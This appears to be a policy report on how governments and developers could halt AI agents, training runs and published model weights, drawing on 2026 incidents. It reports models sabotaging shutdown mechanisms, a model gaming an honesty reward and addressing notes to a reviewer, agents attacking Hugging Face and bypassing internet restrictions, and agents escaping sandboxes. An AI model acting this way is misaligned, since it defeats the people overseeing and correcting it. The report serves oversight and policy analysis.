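An AI agent consists of a model and a program that runs it. The model produces text, which may include a request to send an email or delete a file. The program carries out the request, using the accounts and passwords the company has given it. If someone stops the model, the program receives no new requests but may still carry out the ones it already has.

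Perez identifies six places at which someone could interrupt a running agent.

| Place of interruption | What stops | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New instructions | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| The connection to a tool or service | The agent's use of that connection | The program may retry, switch tools or find another route | Company that deploys the agent |
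| The server that runs the program | That copy of the program | The program can start again elsewhere, and the model still serves other users | Deploying company or cloud operator |
| The servers that run the model | The model's answers to requests | The program, with requests to tools already sent | Model provider |
| The processors | Computation on chips that the controller can disable | Anything running on other chips | Chip maker or regulator |
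| The power supply | Everything on the local machines | Effects elsewhere, and the cut may destroy logs | Utility or data centre |

The list is not complete. Perez adds, for example, the channel through which agents in a group communicate. None of the forty instruments he surveyed provides for halting at several places at once or states the order in which to act. The European Commission describes its regulatory thinking on AI agents as preliminary.

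Control of an agent that customers use is usually split between the model's provider, the customer and one or more cloud companies. With an internal agent, the developer both provides the model and deploys the agent. If it also owns the servers, one order to one company could cover the first four rows of the table. Technically, a developer's own agents should therefore be among the easiest to stop, but officials may not know which agents are running or what they have started.

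A research agent might start a fine-tuning job that keeps running on the company's cluster after the agent is stopped, and the developer would have to trace and stop that job separately. Code that the agent has already merged into the company's software is harder to deal with, since removing it could break products that depend on it.

Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission that its long-horizon model had posted on GitHub, but other people had already seen it. The submission described a faster way to train a small language model, and several later record-setting entries credited it, including one by an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The result was harmless, but a leaked password or a published software vulnerability could not have been taken back either.

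The order of the steps affects what the agent can still do and what evidence survives. A cautious developer would probably start by copying the logs and cancelling the agent's passwords and access keys, so that it can no longer act on other systems. The developer could then end the program and its jobs, and finally stop the model if the halt order covers it. In an emergency, cancelling the keys should come first. Cutting the power first would be quick, but it could destroy the record of what the agent had done.

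Telling the agent to stop is not a reliable substitute for these steps. Perez describes experiments in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Such tests are artificial, but in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios the rate of misbehaviour involving resistance to shutdown was still about 16%, which is far too high for an order that has to work the first time.

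Agents can also follow instructions from the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command should therefore act on the program and its accounts, which are conventional software. Cancelling an access key works whatever the model outputs, and the company can check who is entitled to cancel it.

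### Finding out whose agents they are

All of this assumes that officials know which company to order, and in July 2026 they could not have known. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts date the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible.

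Hugging Face was able to stop the intrusion without knowing its source because a victim can close its own systems to an attacker. In the table's terms, it cut the agents' connection to one service. It had no control over the program or the model, so the agents could in principle have moved on to another target. Only the company running the agents could stop them at the source, and that company did not yet know it needed to.

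Incident-reporting laws would not have closed this gap. The EU AI Act, for example, requires a provider to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, usually within fifteen days. A developer that does not know its agents caused the incident would not know to report it.

A power to demand information would have been more useful at that stage than a power to halt. Few companies run agents capable of such an attack, so an official who heard of it on 16 July could have asked each of them to search its logs for traffic to Hugging Face. The Commission has been able to request information from providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, although a request about agents used only internally might reopen the dispute over the Act's scope.

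An official could instead have ordered every frontier developer to stop its agents until someone identified the source. The order would have covered the right company from the first day, but also companies that had nothing to do with the attack. Their lawyers could have raised the objection that defeated the first drilling moratorium in 2010, that one operator's failure is not evidence against the rest.

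## Stopping a training run in progress

A training run is easier to trace than a stray AI agent because it occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Stopping one is technically simple, and the developer loses less than the size of the run suggests. The main difficulty is wording the order, because much of the work that makes a model more capable does not require such a large run, and some of it does not change the model's weights at all.

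### What stops and what remains

In a large run, thousands of chips each process a small batch of data, pool their results, update the weights together and start on the next batch. A program called a scheduler assigns the chips to the job. An engineer stops the run by cancelling the job in the scheduler. The chips discard their unfinished work, and the scheduler can assign them to another job almost immediately.

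Stopping a training run leaves its last checkpoint intact. Besides the weights, the checkpoint usually holds the running statistics that the training software uses to adjust them and a record of how far the software has got through the data. Engineers can therefore resume almost exactly where they stopped, on the same chips or, after some adaptation, on a different cluster. If an order named only the data centre, the developer could copy the checkpoint and continue the run in another data centre, so the order should name the run and all its checkpoints.

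A checkpoint is a working model, so if an authority stops a run two-thirds of the way through pre-training, the developer can still fine-tune the partly trained model, test it or give it to staff. The order has to specify whether any of this is allowed.

Developers also use checkpoints to undo recent training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, during reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer, and it was gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour, and changed the tasks. An authority could order a similar rollback, but it would need the company's records to work out when the fault appeared.

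"Stopping" a run can mean pausing, abandoning or deleting it. A developer that pauses a run keeps the checkpoint and intends to resume. A developer that abandons a run no longer intends to resume, but may keep the checkpoint and could later build another model from it. Deleting a run means erasing every checkpoint and every copy of the weights. Barnett doubts that even tamper-proof logs of the whole run could prove deletion, because someone might have extracted the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, which the developer could do more easily than any outsider. An authority that wants to end a run permanently can realistically enforce a ban on resuming it, backed by some control over where the checkpoints are stored.

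### What a two-week halt costs

Suppose a pre-training run needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations and uses 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The run then lasts

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

If a chip costs $2 an hour, the whole run costs about $694 million. A 14-day halt that leaves every chip idle wastes

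100,000 chips × 24 hours × 14 days × $2 = $67.2 million,

which is about a tenth of the cost of the run. The lost work is tiny by comparison. If the software saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop destroys at most an hour of computation, worth $200,000. A developer that has time to save before stopping loses almost nothing.

The halt costs the developer $67 million only if the chips sit idle. If the order lets the developer use them for another model or for customers, the developer recovers much of the money but may also use the time to get ahead in other ways. An authority therefore has to choose between a cheaper halt that frees a great deal of computing power for other work and a more expensive one that keeps the chips idle.

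Idle chips would cost this developer $4.8 million a day. The maximum fine under the AI Kill Switch Act is $20 million a day, about four times as much. If the act covers training at all, obeying an order would therefore be cheaper than paying the maximum fine, counting only computing costs. The developer would also finish two weeks late, which might matter more to it than the money in a close race.

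### What counts as training

An order that bans "training" leaves the company to interpret the word. The table lists five activities a developer carries out in connection with a new model.

| Activity | Does it change the weights? | What happens if the order omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | The largest runs continue |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | The developer goes on improving models it already has |
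| Fine-tuning | Yes | The same, usually in smaller steps |
| Generating training data with an existing model | No | The developer comes out of the halt with better data for the next run |
| Evaluations | No | AI agents under test can still reach outside systems |

A definition based on changing the weights would cover the first three activities. It would also cover customers who fine-tune a model on their own documents, so it would need an exemption for small changes by people outside the company. California's vetoed SB 1047 tied its "full shutdown" to the training of a covered model, but a drafter who borrowed that language would still have to decide these cases.

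Generating training data is harder to catch because it is ordinary inference. The chips do the same work whether the text goes to a customer or into a dataset, and only the company's records show which. A ban on training alone would also miss harm done during evaluations. The Hugging Face intrusion began during a test of OpenAI's models, and the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July also happened during evaluations. But a ban on all evaluations would stop the tests that could show training was safe to resume.

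OpenAI described its pauses differently as its problems changed. Immediately after the intrusion, it stopped frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models "intended for deployment". By late September it was pausing "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)".

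An official should avoid the August wording, because only the company knows what it intends to deploy, and a model built purely for research would fall outside the order. The September wording depends on what a model can do during the activity, which an inspector can check. It suits an authority worried about an agent escaping control. It would help less if the authority's concern is a more capable model, since a pre-training run need not use tools.

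OpenAI has also asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models "during training and evaluation" for potential serious incidents. The company apparently does not expect either term alone to cover both stages.

### What a compute threshold catches

An order can name a single known run, but to cover a class of runs it needs a test for which runs are included. The usual proposal is a limit on the number of operations. A developer can calculate this number before the run starts, and Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to setting such a limit. They say that limits based on a model's capabilities need significant further work.

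Large pre-training runs pass a compute threshold early. The run in the example would pass 10²⁵ operations, the initial threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, in just under three days. It would pass 10²⁶ in 29 days, with four-fifths of the training still to do.

The same threshold can miss reinforcement learning. Two weeks of reinforcement learning on a finished model, using 10,000 of the developer's chips, takes about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than half of the lower threshold and about 1% of the pre-training total. A company could repeat this indefinitely if the rule counted each run separately.

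Counting all the computation that ever went into a model closes that gap, but it also prohibits an afternoon's fine-tuning of a large model. The Sanders and Casar bill seems to accept this, since its ban covers modifying or fine-tuning any system above the threshold. A drafter might instead exempt modifications that add less than 1% to the total. That would allow the afternoon's fine-tuning but also, narrowly, the two weeks of reinforcement learning, even though a small amount of well-chosen training can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

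Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ a year later on the slowest estimate and about 8 × 10²⁴ on the fastest, which would put it below both thresholds. Developers can also get better results without further training by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. If a rule applies only to large clusters, a developer may be able to spread one run over several smaller ones.

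This erosion hardly matters for an order that lasts a few weeks, but it is a serious problem for a standing ban, which would need somebody with the power to lower the number quickly.

### OpenAI's pauses

Developers stopped or delayed training several times in 2026, always by their own choice. The table covers the main cases.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Independent confirmation | Has it ended? |
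|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work | None published | Yes |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | One reinforcement learning run | The same | None published | Yes, on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Security testing with AI agents | None published | Yes, on 1 October |
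| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models, for several weeks | Reinforcement learning on other tasks | None published | Mostly, by 31 August |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pre-training for its next model | Product releases and research | None, though its share prospectus mentions a delay | Not by 30 November |

Work on customer products continued throughout OpenAI's August pause (Fortune, 2026). The company held back its biggest reinforcement learning run longer than the rest, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

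OpenAI announced the two-week pause in the past tense, so the public probably learned of it only after it ended. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the model's release. That is some evidence about the release, which customers could see for themselves, but not about what was running on the training clusters.

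Under the August changes, if OpenAI's monitoring found a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. Otherwise the company expected them to pause the activity.

On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes what followed, based on the company's own report. The run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The 30-minute rule may not have applied to this kind of alert. Even so, an official outside the company would probably not have been faster, because they would first have had to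 learn of the incident and write an order.

OpenAI permanently stopped training that model and then paused the rest. On 23 October it disclosed that it had restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report. For about three weeks, people outside the company could reasonably have believed the pause was still in force. The restart came three days after Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing models without outside approval.

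The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which is counted from the incident itself. OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, and its reply to the Florida motion dated it to about 25 September, so most of its frontier work may have stopped for only about six days. OpenAI also described the restart as covering reinforcement learning and internal inference, so pre-training may never have stopped.

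During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults before restarting. If those agents ran on its most capable models, the pause made an exception for the same behaviour that had caused it. An official order would need a similar exception, with someone independent monitoring the work done under it.

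### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic paused only part of a training run. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in many environments, each consisting of a task, the tools for doing it and a way of scoring the result. A developer can withdraw some environments and continue the run with the others.

In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than a tenth of them for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and readmitted those only after repairing them. Nothing in the company's account implies that training as a whole stopped.

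Anthropic went further in its August pause, after its models broke into real systems during evaluations. It withdrew the higher-risk environments for its unreleased models and built a classifier to catch escape attempts. It also suspended external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. By 31 August it had resumed most reinforcement learning, but some environments still awaited manual review or a better classifier. Nolan (2026) described the company as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause.

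On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented OpenAI and Anthropic quite differently. Five days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Judging by the dates in its later post, some of its riskier training was probably already on hold. This is consistent with its earlier statement, since Anthropic never claimed to have stopped a whole model's training, but an outsider comparing the companies that week could not have known how similarly they were acting.

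A halt order could copy this method and suspend only the environments that teach a dangerous skill or reward cheating, which would put little burden on the developer. But an inspector would need the full list of environments and enough expertise to judge which ones to suspend. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed faults that its monitors flagged.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No run was under way, so the company only postponed the start. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press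 report, adds that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

The delay is hard to verify. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. An authority could similarly require signed statements, with penalties for lying. These would be weaker than an inspection, but they would give the people who sign them a personal reason to be accurate.

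### How much time a halt buys

The 2026 pauses gave the companies time to make repairs. Anthropic built its classifier, and OpenAI found and fixed escape routes in its research systems. But two weeks seems short, since an agent still got through OpenAI's systems in September after the company hardened them in August. OpenAI considered that incident much less severe than some earlier ones.

Research continues during a halt on training and can recover lost time. If a developer delays the start of the 145-day run by six weeks and then uses better methods developed in the meantime, those methods would shorten the run by about 17 days at Barnett's slowest estimate of progress. At his fastest, they would shorten it by 54 days, more than the delay. These are rough figures for the field, and a developer benefits only if its researchers have the new methods ready. Interrupting a run halfway loses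 more time, because engineers cannot easily switch to new methods without starting again.

The research may also be getting faster. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the increase to help from AI. In response, Anthropic is trying a small experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and the company decides which work that is.

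The other objection is competition from rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, arguing against one developer pausing alone. Amodei still calls a general stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He says the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese companies by more than six to 12 months.

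Those gaps roughly limit what an order against a single company can achieve. A halt of two weeks, or even six, is shorter than the gaps, and the developer can use it to fix a fault in a particular model. If the halt lasts six months, another company will probably have trained something comparable, and the order will mainly have changed which company got there first. An order covering every American developer would prevent this among American companies, but foreign developers would continue.

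Barnett, who favours giving governments the power to stop AI development, accepts much of this. He argues that holding back progress for more than a few months would probably require restrictions on AI research as well as on training. Governments might have to keep track of leading researchers and interview them about their work, a far more intrusive power than stopping a training run. He adds that these controls would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

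## Withdrawing weights that have been released

An order against a training run or a hosted model works because a known company controls the machines. Once the weights are published, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on machines the developer doesn't control. They don't need to contact the developer again, because the file contains only numbers and the software that runs it comes from other people. An order to the developer then affects only the developer's own activities.

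### How quickly copies spread

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) fills 2 terabytes if the developer uses two bytes for each. A 10-gigabit link, which many universities and data centres have, carries 10 billion bits a second, and a byte is eight bits. Copying the model therefore takes

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

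In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 four hours and 38 minutes after it received the government's letter. In that time a single fast connection could copy a trillion-parameter model ten times. If everyone with a copy passed it to one new person every 27 minutes, there would be 1,024 copies after ten rounds. Most people have slower connections, but file-sharing software such as BitTorrent partly compensates by letting them share pieces of a file before they have all of it.

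Published files are often smaller than 2 terabytes, because developers and users compress the weights by storing each parameter less precisely. On 29 October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has about 1.05 trillion parameters. The official file is just over 1 terabyte, and the smallest version that volunteers have made is 298 gigabytes, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). That version takes four minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second.

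### Who can run a copy

Running a model of this size is much harder than storing it, because all the weights have to be in fast memory. Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its parameters for each piece of text, which saves computation but not memory, since it uses different parameters each time.

The compressed version of Mistral's Large 4 runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, needs at least eight GB300 chips, and a setup for serving many users has 64 or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

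| File | Size | Copying time at 10 gigabits a second | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, as published | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | At least eight Nvidia GB300 chips |
| Mistral Large 4, official version | Just over 1 TB | 14 minutes | Eight chips in Mistral's own examples |
| Mistral Large 4, Mistral's compressed version | 610 GB | 8 minutes | Four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips |
| Mistral Large 4, smallest volunteer version | 298 GB | 4 minutes | Possibly one desktop computer with 512 GB of memory |

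A server with eight such chips costs several hundred thousand dollars. Most individuals cannot afford one, but a university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group can, and people can also rent the chips by the hour.

Determined individuals can run the model more cheaply. Staff at Hugging Face ran Large 4 on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, which Apple sold for about $9,500 in 2025. They must have used a heavily compressed version, since even the 610-gigabyte file would not fit, and heavy compression usually makes a model less accurate. The computer produced about 15 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word), so a task needing a million tokens of output would take about 18 and a half hours. That is fast enough for one person asking questions but far too slow for hundreds of AI agents. Hardware therefore limits how much one person can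 do with a copy more than it limits who can use one.

### What an order can still stop

After a release, an order can still bind organisations that an official can name.

| Target | Can an order stop it? | Who has to act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own downloads | Yes | Developer | People who have already downloaded the weights keep them |
| The developer's hosted service for the same model | Yes | Developer | Customers can move to another host |
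| New versions | Yes | Developer | Others can keep improving the published version |
| Copies on public platforms | Mostly | Hugging Face, GitHub and similar sites | Staff must find renamed and altered copies |
| Commercial services that run the model | Mostly | Each service | The order binds only companies within the authority's reach |
| Use by known firms | Partly | Each firm | Internal use is hard to check |
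| Private copies, altered or not | No | Every holder | Nobody knows who they all are |
| Hosts abroad | No, unless their government cooperates | Each host | The order has no force there |

Stopping new versions can matter a good deal. Mistral's Large 4 scored 28% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, at its preview on 6 October, and 41% when its weights were released, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. An order at the preview stage would have held back that improvement as well as the weights. Once the weights are public, other companies can train the model further, though few have Mistral's staff and computing power.

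A developer's licence can help an official reach commercial services. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model's licence lets people modify it and use it commercially, but a company needs a separate licence from Mistral to offer it as a service to others. Mistral should therefore know which companies are lawfully hosting the model, which a developer would not learn from a fully permissive licence. An order could require Mistral to stop granting these separate licences and, if the contracts allow, to end existing ones.

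Public platforms can remove a copy quickly once someone reports it, but finding all the copies takes work. A platform can recognise an identical file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, but compressing or fine-tuning the model changes the hash. For example, Unsloth, an outside company, offers a compressed version called *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF* on Hugging Face under its own account. Its name makes it easy to find, but someone trying to evade an order would choose a different name.

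Governments can also act against firms that use a model. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the White House hinted at sanctions and at barring American companies from using Chinese models. It accused Chinese developers of illicit distillation, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Such a ban would probably keep a model out of banks and listed companies, which have lawyers and auditors, but it would do little to stop a criminal running the model on a rented server.

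### The LLaMA leak, 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, four models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. On 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta tried to recover the weights that month, without a government order.

On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the models, and Hugging Face did so. On 20 March Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a code-sharing site, about a script that downloaded the weights from another server. GitHub removed the script the next day.

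By then other people had built on the models. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the same model that they had fine-tuned for less than $600. The removals made LLaMA harder to find on two large websites, but anyone with the BitTorrent link could still download it from other users.

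Meta's licence, which barred commercial use, probably had more effect than the removals. It gave companies reason to keep LLaMA out of their products, and several groups trained similar models from scratch so that businesses could use them legally. This fits the table's division between companies, which are more or less within reach, and private users, who are not. In July 2023 Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

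The removals also had an uncertain legal basis because, as @IT points out, lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. A platform that contested a notice might have won. A statutory halt order would not depend on copyright, but enforcing it would still mean removing the same number of copies.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek, 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and offered the model through a free app. On 28 January the Garante, the Italian data protection authority that had acted against ChatGPT in 2023, asked the company what personal data it collected and where it kept them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing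 Italian users' data immediately.

The order did not cover the weights, which stayed on Hugging Face. Microsoft had begun offering R1 on its cloud service the day before the order. An Italian company could still run the same model on its own computers or pay another host to run it.

The Garante was protecting personal data, and someone who runs R1 on their own machine sends nothing to DeepSeek, so downloaded copies did not create the problem it had identified. If the authority had been worried about what the model could do, an order against the app would have been much less effective. It would have removed the most convenient way to use the model but left its abilities available to anyone with suitable hardware.

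### What "recall" could mean for a downloaded model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request a model's recall and makes no exception for open weights. The Act's definition of recall, written for AI systems, covers any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider, its removal from service, or the disabling of its use by deployers. If the Commission applied this definition to downloaded weights, all three would be hard to achieve.

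- **Return.** Someone can send a file back and still have it.
- **Removal from service.** Firms could take the model out of their products, but the provider has no technical means of making them do so.
- **Disabling use.** The provider would need some control built into the weights before release.

The third option does not yet exist in a usable form. Barnett and colleagues list possible ways to limit the spread of AI, including models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes. They judge that neither of these has a working prototype yet, but they see no technological obstacle to restricting open releases or giving access only to selected users.

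A recall modelled on this definition would also not cover hobbyists, because the Act's term "deployer" excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes.

The Commission's request also would not bind everyone who distributes the model. Hugging Face is not the provider of Large 4, so officials would have to ask it to remove copies voluntarily or use another law to compel it. The request usually would not bind someone who publishes a modified version either. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and compressing a model uses almost none.

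A recall would probably consist of the provider closing its download page, telling known customers and hosts to stop using the model, and asking platforms to remove copies. The provider could then argue that it had complied because these measures aimed to disable the model's use, even if thousands of people ignored them. The Commission could close the case while the model was still widely used.

A recall of released weights would be somewhat more effective if developers had to register everyone who downloads a powerful model. Some developers already ask people to give their name and accept a licence before downloading. Developers could use the register to contact downloaders about a recall, as carmakers contact car owners, but it would not include people who got the model from someone else.

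### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has gone further than recall and ordered companies to destroy models, mainly when they built the models with data they had obtained or used improperly.

In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. The agency alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

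The second case concerned Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system often misidentified customers and that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused innocent people. In December 2023 the company agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, and tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

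The FTC required each company to swear in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed the material, and relied on those statements to confirm the deletion. This method is reasonable for a company with a known address, and even an inspection could not have proved that no hidden copy existed.

Requiring a sworn statement that all copies have been deleted would work fairly well for a frontier developer that has never released its weights, since officials would know who has to swear. A developer that has published its weights can swear only that it has deleted its own copies. Deleting those would not remove the copies other people hold, and it could do harm, because the developer might need the model to study its faults and build defences against it.

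### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models lag behind the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. The length of this lag determines how long a halt on a closed model can keep its abilities from becoming widely available.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at 4.4 months in September, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described its report as partly advocacy, but its estimate is more credible because it is close to Epoch AI's.

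The most recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. Several major open models were roughly two to six months behind when their weights were released. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open models on 3 December, was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

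The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In August the UK government's AI testing institute estimated it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

These figures measure how far open models trail the closed models that the public can use. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer. It is also longer for people with modest hardware. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 below.

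The June order against Anthropic shows how such a lag can limit a halt. By 4 November, less than five months after Anthropic released Fable 5, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher general score on Raschka's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be weaker at hacking, the ability that worried officials. But if the government had kept Fable 5 offline until the end of the year, it would have been blocking a model that open models had overtaken in most other respects.

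Open models are much closer to one another in ability, so withdrawing one achieves little. When Mistral released Large 4, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was one percentage point behind it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and another Chinese model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, matched it on a test of finding and repairing software flaws. Even if every copy of Large 4 had been recalled, people who wanted those abilities could have downloaded other models.

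### Whether to restrict release

The main argument for restricting the release of weights is that nobody can take back a dangerous model once it is released, while a developer can still publish a harmless model a few months after officials mistakenly hold it back. Barnett and colleagues consider limits on open release essential to most plans for halting dangerous AI, because the spread of weights could make control impossible.

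Safeguards also work less well once a model's weights are public. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests in its own tests, the highest rate it has measured for an open model, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. If someone finds a bypass, Mistral can publish a corrected version. It can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, though, and those who want to misuse the model will keep the old one. Anthropic, by contrast, could update Fable 5's safeguards for every user at once.

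Anthropic has long argued that open models lack adequate protection against misuse in cyberattacks and biology, and it sells closed models that compete with them. Companies that oppose regulating open models have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run such models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, circulated an open letter against regulating them when the White House hinted at restrictions in July. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed it. Google and OpenAI joined a day late, and @IT does not report that Anthropic ever signed.

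The signatories' side has good arguments apart from its commercial interests. Defenders need capable models that will not refuse their requests. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests for help, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model. Opponents of restrictions also point out that building a biological or nuclear weapon involves practical obstacles that a model cannot remove. That argument is weaker for cyberattacks, which need little besides software.

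Some customers choose open models partly because nobody can withdraw them. Businesses that had built on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a dispute between its maker and the US government. A company that runs Mistral's Large 4 on its own servers doesn't face that risk, and Mistral advertises the control this gives its customers.

Restrictions in one country may also move users to another country's models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that Chinese laboratories have become the default source of open models because American releases are rare and unpredictable. It proposes giving American developers legal permission to cooperate on security threats in return for releasing capable open models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

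That condition gives advocates of restriction part of what they want, since the proposal requires a decision before publication. The two sides still disagree about how dangerous a model must be before it fails it. A sensible test would measure what the release adds to the models people can already download. By that test, officials in October would have had little reason to stop Large 4. They would have more reason to examine an open model clearly ahead of all the others, especially in cybersecurity.

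The lag helps officials apply such a test, because they can usually watch how people use closed models of similar ability for several months before an open equivalent arrives. Developers also increasingly announce a model before they publish its weights. @IT reports that these delays have grown and that developers now delay more often for commercial reasons than for safety reviews. Mistral offered Large 4 through its API on 6 October and promised the weights by the end of the month. A regulator with the power to stop the release would have had 23 days to test the model and decide.

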